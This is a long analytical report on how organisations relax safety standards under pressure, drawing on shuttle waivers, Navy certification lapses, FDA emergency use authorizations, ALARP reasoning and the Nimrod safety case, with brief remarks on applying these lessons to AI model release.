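The board also found that the programme's list of critical parts had 4,222 entries for failures that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. About three quarters of these entries (3,233) had waivers. NASA granted a waiver whenever it could not redesign or replace a part, so the high total partly reflects how hard it was to change the shuttle's design. The lack of follow-up is more worrying, because more than 36% of the waivers (over 1,160) had not been reviewed in ten years, and only expert users could search the records effectively. The board treated the backlog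 as a sign of weak monitoring but did not trace the foam strike to any one overdue waiver.

The board recommended creating an independent technical authority to separate safety decisions from deadlines. Only this authority could waive technical standards. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The aviation journalist Graham Warwick quotes a board member, Stephen Turcotte, on the reason: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies. For the foam, that power would probably have mattered more than control over waivers, because the managers who wanted to keep flying had themselves decided how to classify it.

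NASA created a line of technical authority separate from programme management. It follows the same principle in its current rule that whoever oversees a requirement grants any relief from it.

### Expired certificates in the Pacific

In the summer of 2017, two US destroyers based in Japan, USS Fitzgerald and USS John S. McCain, collided with merchant ships about two months apart, killing seventeen sailors. Crews of such ships must regularly renew certificates in skills from seamanship to firing missiles. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that 37% of the warfare certificates of cruiser and destroyer crews based in Japan had expired by June 2017. The share had risen more than fivefold in two years. CNN (2017) reported that eight of the eleven ships had expired certificates in mobility and seamanship.

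A US Navy ship could keep operating with an expired certificate, but its captain first had to write a plan to reduce the risk, and officers further up the chain of command had to approve it. WTKR's *US Navy ships in deadly collisions had dismal training records* (2017) attributes this explanation to Admiral Bill Moran, then the Navy's second most senior officer.

Renewing the certificates took time that the crews did not have. GAO had reported in May 2015 that the Japan-based ships' operating schedules had no dedicated training periods, so crews trained at sea or in short gaps between voyages. A captain could promise to catch up on training but could not add time for it to the schedule. Senior officers could approve each plan as a reasonable exception for one ship, even when most of the ships had the same exception.

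The figures for the two ships are less clear. According to GantNews, Fitzgerald had 15 expired certificates out of 22 on 26 June 2017, nine days after its collision, and McCain had 7 out of 22. *USS Fitzgerald, McCain Lacked Training Certifications* (The Maritime Executive, 2017) instead reports that Fitzgerald lacked all 10 of its warfare certificates and McCain lacked 6 of 10. It also says the Navy objected to GAO's findings. Some of the lapses had no bearing on the collisions. For example, McCain's cruise missile certificate had expired 28 months earlier, but its crew did not need that certificate to avoid the tanker it hit. The numbers are better evidence of how the Navy treated expired certificates than of what caused either collision.

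After the collisions, the Navy cancelled the existing mitigation plans and required higher-level approval for new ones. It also set up a separate group in Japan to oversee training and certification, and changed how it teaches officers to drive ships. The Senate asked GAO to check whether the Navy was evaluating the new training, since a revised course could become a formality too.

### The Osprey's open risks

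The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. Four Osprey crashes between March 2022 and November 2023 killed 20 US service members. GAO and the Naval Air Systems Command, which manages the aircraft, published separate reviews in December 2025.

GAO counted 34 known but unresolved safety risks in the Osprey's systems. The Navy's review found that the Osprey's unresolved catastrophic risks were older, on average, than those of any other aircraft in its inventory. Some had been open for more than a decade. The review also concluded that the aircraft's total risk had been growing since it entered service.

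Military risk acceptances cover one hazard at a time and have no general expiry date. A programme can therefore have a valid signature for every risk while its total risk keeps rising and repairs fall further behind.

The deadliest of the four crashes killed eight people off Japan in November 2023, after a gear broke up inside a gearbox. The military grounded the fleet for about three months, then let it fly again under restrictions, including a limit on how far crews could go from a suitable landing site. The military will have to rely on such restrictions into the 2030s, because replacing the gearboxes with ones made from purer steel will take that long. GAO recommended a better process for dealing with known risks and clearer oversight of that process.

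### Did anyone break the rules?

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger and described a pattern she called the "normalization of deviance". A group gets a result it did not expect from its design, investigates, finds a reason to consider the result acceptable, and then treats it as normal when judging the next one. Each step can be small, well documented and sincere, but after several steps the group accepts something it would have rejected at the start.

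The O-rings are her main example. NASA went from expecting no erosion to accepting 0.090 inches of it. A member of the commission suggested to Mulloy that the standard for flying had loosened as the damage got worse. Mulloy agreed that it had in the case where the main ring had failed.

Vaughan set out to learn whether the Challenger launch was a case of misconduct, which by her definition required broken rules. She examined the three most controversial apparent violations in depth and reports that they were "completely in accordance with NASA rules" (quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*). Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003) notes that the Columbia board later looked for the same pattern in both shuttle accidents.

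The inquiry reports largely support Vaughan. Weeks was entitled to sign the 1983 waiver, and Mulloy to lift the launch constraint. Columbia's managers could leave the foam off their agenda because it was only an "action". In the Pacific, the Navy had a regular procedure for sailing with expired certificates.

People did break some rules, however. NASA required Marshall to report launch constraints to the programme's managers, but Marshall did not. During Columbia's last flight, the management team did not meet every day, although regulations required it to. Most of these breaches were failures to tell other people about a risk, whereas the decisions to accept it usually followed procedure. With stricter enforcement, Aldrich would therefore have learned of the launch constraint, but Mulloy could still have waived it six times.

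Organisations also revise their expectations when they learn something, so a revision isn't always the normalization Vaughan describes. Thiokol later showed in a test that a ring could seal with 0.125 inches missing, which was a legitimate reason to think the margin was larger than 5%. A useful way to tell learning from normalization is to look at how an organisation responds when a prediction fails. Engineers found erosion of 0.171 inches, nearly twice the predicted maximum and more than any ring had survived in a test, and the next shuttle launched about a month later.

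### Exceptions that led to action

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, handles exceptions differently. The Navy created it in 1963, two months after the submarine USS Thresher sank, killing everyone aboard. Each existing submarine had to operate under limits on its depth and manoeuvres until it passed a new certification. The limits reduced the danger immediately and gave commanders a reason to want the certification work finished, because a submarine that cannot dive deep is less useful.

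The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that SUBSAFE grants few waivers. A programme manager who wants to adapt a requirement needs approval from both the organisation with final authority over it and the one that checks compliance. The board also praised an independent company that verifies Air Force rockets before launch. Those rockets failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones, but the two groups probably differed in more than their safety reviews.

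NASA's handling of the heat shield for Artemis II, its first crewed flight around the Moon since 1972, is a more recent case. The Orion capsule returned from an uncrewed test in December 2022 with charred material missing from more than 100 places on its heat shield. Engineers eventually concluded that trapped gas had built up pressure and cracked the material. By then, NASA had already attached a shield of the same type to the capsule for Artemis II.

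In December 2024, NASA announced that it would use that shield anyway. It changed the capsule's path through the atmosphere to reduce the cracking, postponed the flight and planned an improved shield for later missions. Critics, including former astronaut Charles Camarda, argued that NASA still did not understand the problem well enough to risk a crew. Artemis II flew in April 2026, and its four astronauts returned safely.

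NASA accepted the known flaw in this case only after investigating it for two years, and it changed the flight because of what it learned. With the shuttle's foam, it had launched before the investigation was due to finish. The safe landing is weaker evidence that NASA was right, since shuttles had also landed safely with eroded seals. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, compared relying on past safe flights to "a kind of Russian roulette".

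### The waivers that no inquiry examines

Investigators examine waivers after an accident, but hardly anyone tracks a waiver from signing until the equipment is scrapped. Harmless waivers are therefore badly undercounted, and these cases cannot show what share of waivers end in disaster.

That share may be small. The shuttle programme had 3,233 waivers for critical parts in 2003, and it lost two shuttles in 113 flights. Even if a waiver had contributed to each loss, nearly all the others had not. In Japan, at least six of the eight ships with expired seamanship certificates were not in the fatal collisions.

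But an uneventful record does not prove that a waiver was safe. Challenger was lost on the shuttle's 25th mission. If a waived part adds a 1-in-100 chance of disaster to every flight, there is still about a 78% chance of completing 25 flights without that disaster.

A fairer study would choose a sample of waivers before anyone knew how they would turn out, then follow all of them. Organisations can collect much of the information needed without waiting for an accident, by recording how many waivers are open, how old they are and how many have missed a review. GAO did something similar with the Navy's training certificates, and it first warned about the ships in Japan two years before the collisions.

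## How does an emergency use authorization lower the standard of evidence openly?

In the shuttle and destroyer cases, officials relaxed a safety standard one exception at a time, and the people above them often knew little about it. US law provides a more public way to relax the standard of evidence for medical products. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally lets a new product onto the market only after its maker has shown that it is safe and works. In an emergency, the agency can issue an emergency use authorization (EUA), which permits use on less evidence. The FDA has had this power since 2004 and used it far more for COVID-19 than for any earlier threat.

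### The steps in section 564

The FDA's power to issue emergency use authorizations comes from section 564 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (titled *Authorization for medical products for use in emergencies* in the U.S. Code). Before the FDA can authorize a product, the secretary of health and human services must declare that circumstances justify it, on one of four grounds. The secretary of homeland security can find a heightened risk of a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear attack in the United States, and the secretary of defense can find a similar risk to US forces. The health secretary can find a public health emergency, or rely on a threat that the government has already identified as material. For COVID-19, the health secretary issued the declaration for tests on 4 February 2020 and the one for drugs and vaccines in late March.

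The FDA then judges each product separately. It must conclude that the disease is serious or life-threatening and that no adequate, approved alternative is available. It must also reasonably believe that the product "may be effective" and that its "known and potential benefits" outweigh its "known and potential risks". The agency must consider data from well-controlled clinical trials "if available", so it can authorize a product that nobody has tested in such a trial.

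The requirement about alternatives accounts for the harm of delay indirectly, without anyone having to estimate how many people would die while waiting. If an approved treatment already works, patients lose little by waiting for better data on a new one, and the new one can't receive emergency authorization.

The difference from ordinary approval is clear from two government reviews, HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies To Address the Need* (2022) and GAO's *COVID-19* (2020):

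| | Full approval | Emergency use authorization |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Evidence that the product works (for devices, a "reasonable assurance") | Reasonable belief that it may work |
| Benefits and risks | Known benefits outweigh known risks | Known and potential benefits outweigh known and potential risks |
| Human trials of drugs and vaccines | Typically three phases | Whatever data exist |
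| Safety follow-up for a vaccine | Usually six months | For COVID-19, a median of at least two months |
| Alternatives | Not part of the test | No adequate approved product is available |
| End date | None | When the declaration ends, or earlier if the FDA revokes it |

Each authorization must state which disease it covers and what the FDA concluded about the product's benefits, risks and safety. For an unapproved product, the FDA also sets conditions, as far as the emergency allows. One condition is that health workers and patients be told that the authorization is for emergency use, what the significant benefits and risks are, and how much about them is unknown. The FDA usually has the manufacturer supply this information in fact sheets. Other conditions require people to report side effects and manufacturers to keep records. The FDA can also restrict who distributes the product and who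 receives it.

The FDA must promptly publish and explain every authorization and revocation. It can revoke an authorization when the emergency has passed, when the product no longer meets the criteria, or when public health otherwise requires it. It can therefore withdraw a drug without proving that the drug is harmful, as long as the reasons for allowing it no longer hold.

The time limits are looser, since the FDA must review authorizations "periodically" but the law sets no interval. If an authorization lasts more than a year, the government must explain to the product's sponsor in writing what is preventing full approval, though it can then let the authorization continue. The statute also leaves these decisions to the agency's discretion, which makes them hard to challenge in court.

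### Hydroxychloroquine, March to June 2020

The FDA authorized two malaria drugs, hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine, on 28 March 2020 for hospital patients with COVID-19 who could not join a clinical trial. The FDA (2020) described the evidence it had relied on in the memorandum that later ended the authorization. Both drugs had acted against the virus in laboratory studies. A brief report on 100 patients in China described improvement, and a French survey of 20 patients found less virus after six days than in a comparison group not chosen at random. Reviewers thought it reasonable to expect that patients with less virus would do better. Doctors had also prescribed both drugs for years, so their side effects were well known.

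New findings undermined this evidence within eleven weeks. FDA pharmacologists reexamined the laboratory studies and calculated that the authorized doses would leave far too little free drug in the lungs to stop the virus, while much larger doses would be toxic. A randomized trial with 150 patients found that hydroxychloroquine did not clear the virus any faster.

The most important evidence came from RECOVERY, a large British trial. Of the 1,542 patients randomly assigned to hydroxychloroquine, 25.7% died within 28 days, compared with 23.5% of the 3,132 who received only usual care. The difference may be due to chance, since the results were compatible with a death rate anywhere from 2% lower to 26% higher with the drug. But they made a useful benefit very unlikely. The investigators announced this on 5 June, and the FDA revoked the authorization on 15 June.

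The revocation worked quickly, but the reporting condition worked poorly. Doctors who used the drugs under the authorization were supposed to report what happened to each patient. By late May, the national stockpile had sent about 2.4 million courses of hydroxychloroquine to state and local authorities, and the government had outcomes for 1,763 patients, or about one for every 1,360 courses. Many courses had probably not reached a patient, so the share of treated patients with reported outcomes was higher, but nobody knew by how much.

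Better reporting would not have shown whether the drug reduced or increased deaths, because the reports had no comparison group. About 32% of the patients in them had died, but no one could tell whether more or fewer would have died without the drug. RECOVERY had a control group, so it could measure the difference. An authority that gives early permission therefore needs to make sure someone is running a study that could overturn it. In this case, researchers in another country happened to be running one.

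The authorization also harmed people who did not have COVID-19. GAO found that it raised demand for the drugs and contributed to shortages for patients who took them for approved uses, such as treating lupus.

### Antibody tests, March 2020 to 2021

Antibody tests check blood for signs of a past infection and cannot diagnose a current one. On 16 March 2020, the FDA let companies sell them without authorization. A company had to validate its own test, notify the agency, and state in its test reports that the FDA had not reviewed the product. Only laboratories with a certificate for complex testing were supposed to use these tests. The FDA expected antibody tests to be useful mainly for research and wanted its reviewers to concentrate on tests for current infections.

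Demand for antibody tests turned out to be much wider. *Antibody (Serology) Tests for COVID-19* (West, Kobokovich et al., 2021) describes how politicians presented the tests as a way to reopen the economy, although scientists did not yet know how well past infection protected anyone. By the end of April, companies were selling 164 of these tests under the policy, but in early May only 12 tests on the market had been through an EUA review.

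The city of Laredo, Texas, spent $500,000 on tests that it mistakenly thought could diagnose active infections. The manufacturer advertised a specificity of 97%, meaning the test would correctly clear 97% of people who had never had the virus. The actual specificity was close to 20%, so the test wrongly flagged about four in five of those people.

On 4 May, the FDA gave companies ten business days to request an EUA or stop distributing their tests. It also set minimum accuracy levels of 95% specificity and 90% sensitivity (the share of previously infected people whom the test detects). In *Insight into FDA’s Revised Policy on Antibody Tests*, Shah and Shuren, senior FDA officials, presented the change as part of a continuing effort to balance risks and benefits.

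The National Cancer Institute began testing the products itself, which the government had never done before to inform FDA decisions. By early 2021, the FDA had found that two-thirds of the EUA requests for tests the institute evaluated lacked adequate performance data. The HHS Office of Inspector General counted 167 tests that the FDA had removed from its public list by November 2020, and West and colleagues counted 240 by the following spring. They also noted that the ban on selling inaccurate tests did not lead to recalls of those already sold.

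Tests with an EUA did much better. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* puts their specificity at about 95% to 100% and their sensitivity at about 88% to 100%.

Even so, a test that just met the minimum could mislead people. Suppose 1,000 people take one and 50 of them have had the virus. At 90% sensitivity, the test finds 45 of the 50. At 95% specificity, it also flags about 48 of the other 950, so slightly more than half of the positive results are wrong. With Laredo's specificity of about 20%, it would wrongly flag about 760. The May standard removed the worst products, but one positive result was still not a safe reason to stop taking precautions.

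Jeffrey Shuren and Timothy Stenzel, who ran the FDA's work on these tests, later called the March policy "flawed". In excerpts published in Precision Vaccinations' *U.S. FDA’s Experience with COVID-19 Antibody Tests* (2021), they wrote that in hindsight they would not have let companies sell the tests without review.

The FDA had a better reason to relax its rules for tests of current infection. The first test it authorized, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), was unusable in many laboratories for weeks, and no other test was authorized. On 29 February, the agency therefore let qualified laboratories start testing before they applied for an EUA. A later FDA analysis found problems with these laboratory tests too, with design or validation flaws in 82 of 125 requests. But in February 2020 the alternative was very little testing while the virus spread. Antibody tests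 could not identify infectious people, so the country would have lost much less by waiting a few weeks for the FDA to review them.

The FDA has been slow to write down when it would make such an exception again. GAO recommended a policy setting out the conditions for starting and ending this leniency. The FDA agreed and issued draft guidance in May 2024, but GAO still listed the recommendation as partially addressed in February 2025. MedTech Dive reported GAO's warning that, without a policy like this, tests of uncertain accuracy could stay on sale "for an extended period of time" even after enough authorized tests were available.

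### Vaccines and the two-month rule

For vaccines, the FDA published its standard before it had any results to judge. In June 2020, it recommended that a COVID-19 vaccine reduce infection or serious illness by at least 50% compared with a placebo. In October, it added that it expected data from phase 3 trials, the large final stage of human testing, with a median follow-up of at least two months after the last dose, meaning that at least half of the participants had been observed for that long. An FDA official told GAO that the agency wanted a firm minimum partly because the vaccine would be given to healthy people, for whom less risk is acceptable than for seriously ill people receiving a treatment.

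President Trump wanted an authorization before the presidential election on 3 November, which the two-month rule made very unlikely. The White House held up the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October, the FDA included the rule in a briefing document for its outside advisers, and the White House then cleared the guidance, which Trump called a "political hit job".

Pfizer announced on 9 November that its vaccine was more than 90% effective. It applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had enough follow-up, and the FDA granted it on 11 December. Measured from the announcement, waiting for the safety data the rule required delayed the application by at most eleven days, about half as long as the FDA's own review. More than a thousand Americans a day were dying of COVID-19 at the time. Access eleven days earlier would surely have prevented some of those deaths, but only a small part,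 because the first doses were scarce and took weeks to give protection.

In return, the FDA got a reasonable check for side effects that appear within weeks, as most known vaccine side effects do. People were also more likely to trust the result. Officials and medical groups had told GAO that many people might refuse a vaccine if they thought its effectiveness was uncertain.

The rule could do little to reveal rare side effects. Pfizer's main safety data covered about 19,000 vaccinated people, and a side effect that strikes one person in 100,000 would have about an 83% chance of affecting none of them. Waiting six months instead of two would hardly have helped, because finding a rare effect takes more people, and only mass vaccination provides them. In April 2021, federal agencies paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine after the monitoring that continued past authorization turned up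 six reports of an unusual clotting disorder among nearly seven million doses.

An authorization can also make it harder to collect the evidence for full approval. GAO had warned that people might leave a trial, or decline to join one, once they could get the product elsewhere. The FDA asked companies to plan for this, but after December 2020 the companies offered their COVID-19 vaccines to participants who had received the placebo, which ended much of the long-term comparison between the two groups. Pfizer's vaccine received full approval in August 2021 for people aged 16 and over.

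### Why the vaccine decision held up better

The agency and the statute were the same in all three cases, so neither explains the difference. With antibody tests, the maker alone decided whether the product was good enough, and two-thirds of the later requests failed when an outside laboratory checked. This is the clearest evidence that an authority other than the maker should make that decision.

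Hydroxychloroquine had an outside reviewer, but no one had said beforehand what result would count as good enough. The request came from the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority, an office in the same department as the FDA, and the FDA issued the authorization the same day. The authorization was easy to revoke, which limited the damage. The same office requested the revocation, and the FDA again acted that day.

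The vaccine makers faced an outside reviewer and a published minimum, and they had to keep collecting safety data. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the vaccines were also far better products, and one that exceeds a 50% minimum by 40 points would look good under almost any procedure. The FDA also had months to prepare its vaccine standard but only days for the drugs. Still, it could have set a minimum for antibody tests in March as easily as it did in May. Much depended on whether it set one, which matters for any proposal to copy the EUA for AI models.

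### The option to refuse

People who receive an unapproved product under an EUA must be told that they can accept or refuse it, what happens if they refuse, and what the alternatives are. The person who bears the risk therefore makes part of the decision, unlike the pedestrians in the armoured vehicle example.

A separate law lets the president waive service members' option to refuse. The president must determine in writing that keeping that option is not in the interests of national security, and cannot delegate this decision to a commander or the secretary of defense.

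The first EUA used this arrangement. In October 2004, a federal judge stopped the Pentagon's compulsory anthrax vaccinations because the FDA had not properly approved the vaccine against inhaled anthrax. The Pentagon then asked for an emergency authorization, which the FDA granted in January 2005. President George W. Bush did not waive the option to refuse, so vaccination resumed voluntarily and the military could not punish anyone who declined. In December 2005, the FDA issued a new order confirming that its approval covered inhaled anthrax, and the following year the Pentagon announced that vaccination would again be compulsory for many troops.

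The military handled COVID-19 similarly, making vaccination compulsory only in August 2021, after Pfizer's vaccine had full approval. Civilians had less protection than the phrase "option to refuse" suggests. The Justice Department concluded in July 2021 that the law requires people to be told of the option but does not stop an employer or a university from requiring vaccination, so a worker who refused the vaccine could lose the job.

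### Published reasons and political pressure

The FDA had to publish an explanation but had wide discretion over what it said. GAO compared the four COVID-19 treatments that the FDA had authorized by 9 November 2020. The fact sheets for remdesivir, an antiviral drug, and bamlanivimab, a laboratory-made antibody, described the supporting trials in detail. The fact sheets for hydroxychloroquine and for plasma from recovered patients did not mention the evidence. Only the plasma authorization came with a memorandum explaining the FDA's reasoning.

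For hydroxychloroquine, the FDA wrote such a memorandum on the day of the decision, but the public learned the details only when the agency revoked the authorization in June. Although the standard was public, doctors who prescribed the drug in April could not see how little evidence supported its use.

FDA officials told GAO that laws on trade secrets and confidential business information limited what they could release. GAO recommended that the FDA find a way to disclose its scientific reviews uniformly, as it does for full approvals, and seek new legal powers if needed. On the day GAO's report came out, FDA commissioner Stephen Hahn promised to publish the reviews behind all COVID-19 drug and vaccine authorizations, according to BioPharm International's *FDA Commits to Transparency in EUA Reviews*. The FDA did so for the next two treatments and the first two vaccines, and GAO closed the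 recommendation as implemented.

Publication matters more when people suspect political pressure. Trump had repeatedly promoted hydroxychloroquine, and critics accused the FDA of putting politics ahead of science, as The Nation Thailand's *FDA revokes emergency authorization for antimalarial drugs touted by Trump* (2020) reported. The FDA answered in its June memorandum that the evidence available in March had made it reasonable to believe the drugs might work. It added that doctors were already prescribing them so widely that it was hard to secure supplies for other patients and for trials.

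That answer is hard to refute because so little evidence can satisfy "may be effective" that a decision made under pressure can look the same on paper as one made in good faith. Some evidence suggests that pressure was a wider problem. In a later review, GAO found that FDA and CDC employees had not reported political interference in their scientific work, partly because they feared retaliation, according to Endpoints News' *GAO*. A published number gives staff more protection, because to get a vaccine authorized before the election, somebody would have had to drop the two-month rule in front of the FDA's advisers and the press.

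### How the COVID-19 authorizations are ending

The FDA revoked the vaccine authorizations on 27 August 2025. RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the agency had approved three vaccines for people at higher risk, Moderna's from the age of six months, Pfizer's from five years and Novavax's from twelve years. The approval for Pfizer's vaccine was narrower than its emergency authorization, which had also covered younger children.

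Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026) reports that on 30 June 2026 the health department announced end dates for the remaining authorizations. The declarations for medical devices end on 26 December 2026. They cover tests, respirators and other equipment, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *Public Inspection* (2026). The declaration for drugs and biological products ends on 29 June 2027.

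The department's reason was that approved COVID-19 treatments are now broadly available. The declaration for tests will have been in force for almost seven years when it ends, more than three of them after the government ended the public health emergency in May 2023. Manufacturers that want to keep selling their products will need ordinary FDA clearance or approval. The department gave them six months' notice for devices and a year for drugs.

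## Can a safety case record a reduced safety margin?

The FDA could publish one minimum for every COVID-19 vaccine because they were all meant to prevent the same disease. An oil platform, a military aircraft or an AI model is harder to judge against a single number, so its operator has to argue from the details that it is safe enough. That argument is called a safety case. British industry adopted safety cases partly in response to accidents. Nuclear sites already had them in 1988, when an explosion and fires destroyed the Piper Alpha oil platform and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry into the disaster led to regulations that require them offshore too.

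A safety case can record a reduced margin quite precisely, but that record may not reach the person who decides, as the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed.

### Claims, argument, evidence and context

The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The writer starts with one overall claim and splits it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose work the manual draws on, observes that people often neglect this explanation, presenting many test reports and leaving readers to guess what the reports prove.

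The overall claim also has to state its context, meaning where, how and by whom people will use the system. The armoured vehicle in the earlier example might be safe enough in a valley and dangerous on a mountain pass. A small case for it could look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is safe enough for valley patrols at up to 50 km/h for three months | This holds if it can stop in time, crews respect its limits and mechanics catch worn brakes | The claims below |
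| It can stop in time on the valley's roads | The test track had steeper slopes than any road in the valley | Sixty stops under full load; a survey of the roads |
| Crews stay in the valley and below 50 km/h | Drivers know the limits, and a device caps the speed | Training records; location logs |
| Mechanics will catch worn brake pads before they fail | Pads last about 30 days, and mechanics check them weekly | Wear data from a lighter vehicle |

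The claim in the last row is about this vehicle, but the evidence for it comes from a lighter one. That weakness would be easy to miss in a folder of test certificates.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Operators could nearly always make a system a little safer, so a British safety case also has to show why they did not do more. The risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), the same test that duty holders apply to military flying. An operator may reject a further safety measure only if the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, an October 2025 guide for inspectors at the Office for Nuclear Regulation, traces the test to a 1949 court case and explains that the sacrifice can be money, time or trouble. Whether the operator can afford the measure is irrelevant.

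The law does not set a threshold for gross disproportion. At a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers and, for risks to the public, about two if the risk was low and about ten if it was higher. ONR uses such calculations to support a reasoned argument but does not accept them as a substitute for one.

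Time pressure affects the costs, which can include the profit an operator loses while a plant is shut down. Suppose a chemical plant could fit a second safety valve for £400,000 during a planned shutdown in six months. The valve would prevent an expected 0.1 deaths among workers over 20 years. If the operator values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £200,000. The cost is only twice that, so the operator should fit the valve.

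Fitting the valve today would require an extra shutdown and lose another £400,000 in profit. Having it six months sooner would prevent an expected 0.0025 deaths, valued at £5,000, so the extra cost is 80 times the benefit. Waiting looks reasonable by this calculation, which gives the same answer if the planned shutdown slips by six months, and again if it slips a second time. After enough delays, each of which looked reasonable, the workers have borne most of the risk that the valve should have removed.

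This is a good reason for ONR's rule that it does not generally accept a rise in risk merely because it will be short. The regulator also wants operators to look for a simple measure they can put in place quickly while they work on the full one. For example, the chemical plant might be able to move its workers' break room away from the valve in an afternoon.

Sometimes delay is the hazard. Emptying an old nuclear waste store can raise the risk for a while in order to remove it permanently. McFadden describes how ONR balances the short-term increase against the long-term reduction at such sites. Operators have to compare the risks of the work with the risks of doing nothing, as the army did for its vehicle.

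An operator may count only risks and costs within its own undertaking. It cannot justify a weaker safeguard by pointing to the dangers of someone else's plant, although ONR can consider those dangers in its own decisions. ONR does not think it has the authority to weigh national aims such as "keeping the lights on". By the same logic, an AI company could not use ALARP to justify an early release by arguing that a rival's model was more dangerous.

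Industry has the opposite complaint about the vagueness of the "reasonably practicable" test. Many of the people the Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025) consulted in its review of British nuclear regulation thought that current interpretations of the test made people too risk-averse and added cost and time.

### Writing the shortfall into the case

The brake-pad claim shows how a safety case can record a shortfall. Pads on the lighter vehicle last 30 days, so a weekly check gives mechanics four chances to catch a worn one. Suppose engineers think the heavier vehicle could wear out its pads up to five times as fast. A pad might then last only six days and fail before its first check.

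The writer should therefore mark the claim as unmet and state this doubt next to it. To compensate, mechanics could check the pads daily, which gives them five chances to catch the wear even in the bad case. The safety case should also set a date, such as the end of the first month, by which engineers will have measured wear on this vehicle. If they miss that date, the vehicles stop. A reader can then see how large the margin was supposed to be, how much of it may have gone and what has temporarily replaced it.

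The Ministry of Defence allows projects to pass a milestone with gaps of this kind. *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), its guidance for project teams on ASEMS Online, calls the resulting restrictions "caveats". Whoever approves a caveat should ask how the people who need to know will hear of it, how it will be enforced, and whether it creates new hazards. Caveats can also undermine one another. For example, daily brake checks might take mechanics away from inspecting the steering. The ministry warns against rushing these questions to reach a milestone, and it wants any decision to lift a caveat to go through the normal approval process.

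A clear safety case can even make it easier to accept more risk on purpose. The Military Aviation Authority lists this among the benefits of safety cases, because commanders who understand the argument for normal use can judge what they would give up by going beyond it.

A team may use the same format to excuse a design it no longer wants to change. Kelly calls the result an "apologetic safety case", with the reasoning "X doesn't quite work as intended, but it's OK because..." This tends to happen when a team writes the case after finishing the design, when a redesign would be expensive or embarrassing. An apology can look much like an honest caveat on paper. The best sign of an apology is that nothing would happen if the compensating measure failed or the closing date passed.

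### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Helmand province in Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. It exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. Fuel had touched a hot-air pipe in a compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no fire suppression system.

The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reposted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the danger to design changes made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling. If so, nothing on the aircraft had broken, and mechanics looking for faulty parts would have missed a problem that engineers looking for hazards could have found.

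A safety case was supposed to make those responsible for the Nimrod look for its risks. New regulations in September 2002 required one for every military aircraft, and work on the Nimrod's had begun the year before. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

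BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of a fire caused by the hot-air pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished the job and deliberately did not disclose how much work remained. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports. The project team then rated H73 "tolerable".

The file did record the shortfall for a while. Anyone who read the entry for H73 could see that nobody had properly assessed the fire risk, and could have demanded an assessment or stopped refuelling in the air. With the new rating, the entry no longer showed this gap and gave readers false reassurance.

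The case also contained errors that the aircraft's crews and mechanics would probably have spotted. The compartment had no fire detection and suppression system, although the case described one. The hot-air pipe was in use throughout the flight, but according to the case, crews used it only to start the engines. The case put the chance of a leak from a fuel coupling at one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 such leaks were happening about once a fortnight. Very few people at the Nimrod's base knew that the case existed, and reading all of it required using one particular computer terminal at a BAE Systems site.

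The people who produced the case assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They had become used to fuel leaks, which Haddon-Cave saw as normalization of deviance. They were also working during a reorganisation that required the ministry's logistics branch to cut its costs by 20% in five years. In *XV230 Chapter 13*, which covers this period, Haddon-Cave found that safety had "slipped off the top of the agenda". He concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the loss of XV230.

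The *Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) recommended keeping safety cases, but having the ministry write them itself instead of paying contractors, with a major role for front-line crews and mechanics. It recommended making them short, easy to understand and supported by a single register of risks. It also proposed calling them "risk cases", because their purpose is to manage risk, not to assume safety. The government accepted 80 of the review's 84 recommendations in December 2009.

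Both the aviation manual and the ministry's general guidance still use "safety case" instead of the new name. Ownership did change, and the duty holder in charge of the flying now owns the case once a military aircraft is in service. However, the Military Aviation Authority has since acknowledged that too many cases still contain evidence without an argument to connect it.

### Leveson's objection

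Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper on safety cases in regulation that even carefully prepared safety cases invite confirmation bias. People who are asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports that conclusion, and they will find some. She wanted engineers to start by assuming that the system is unsafe and look for ways it could cause harm. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases prevent accidents.

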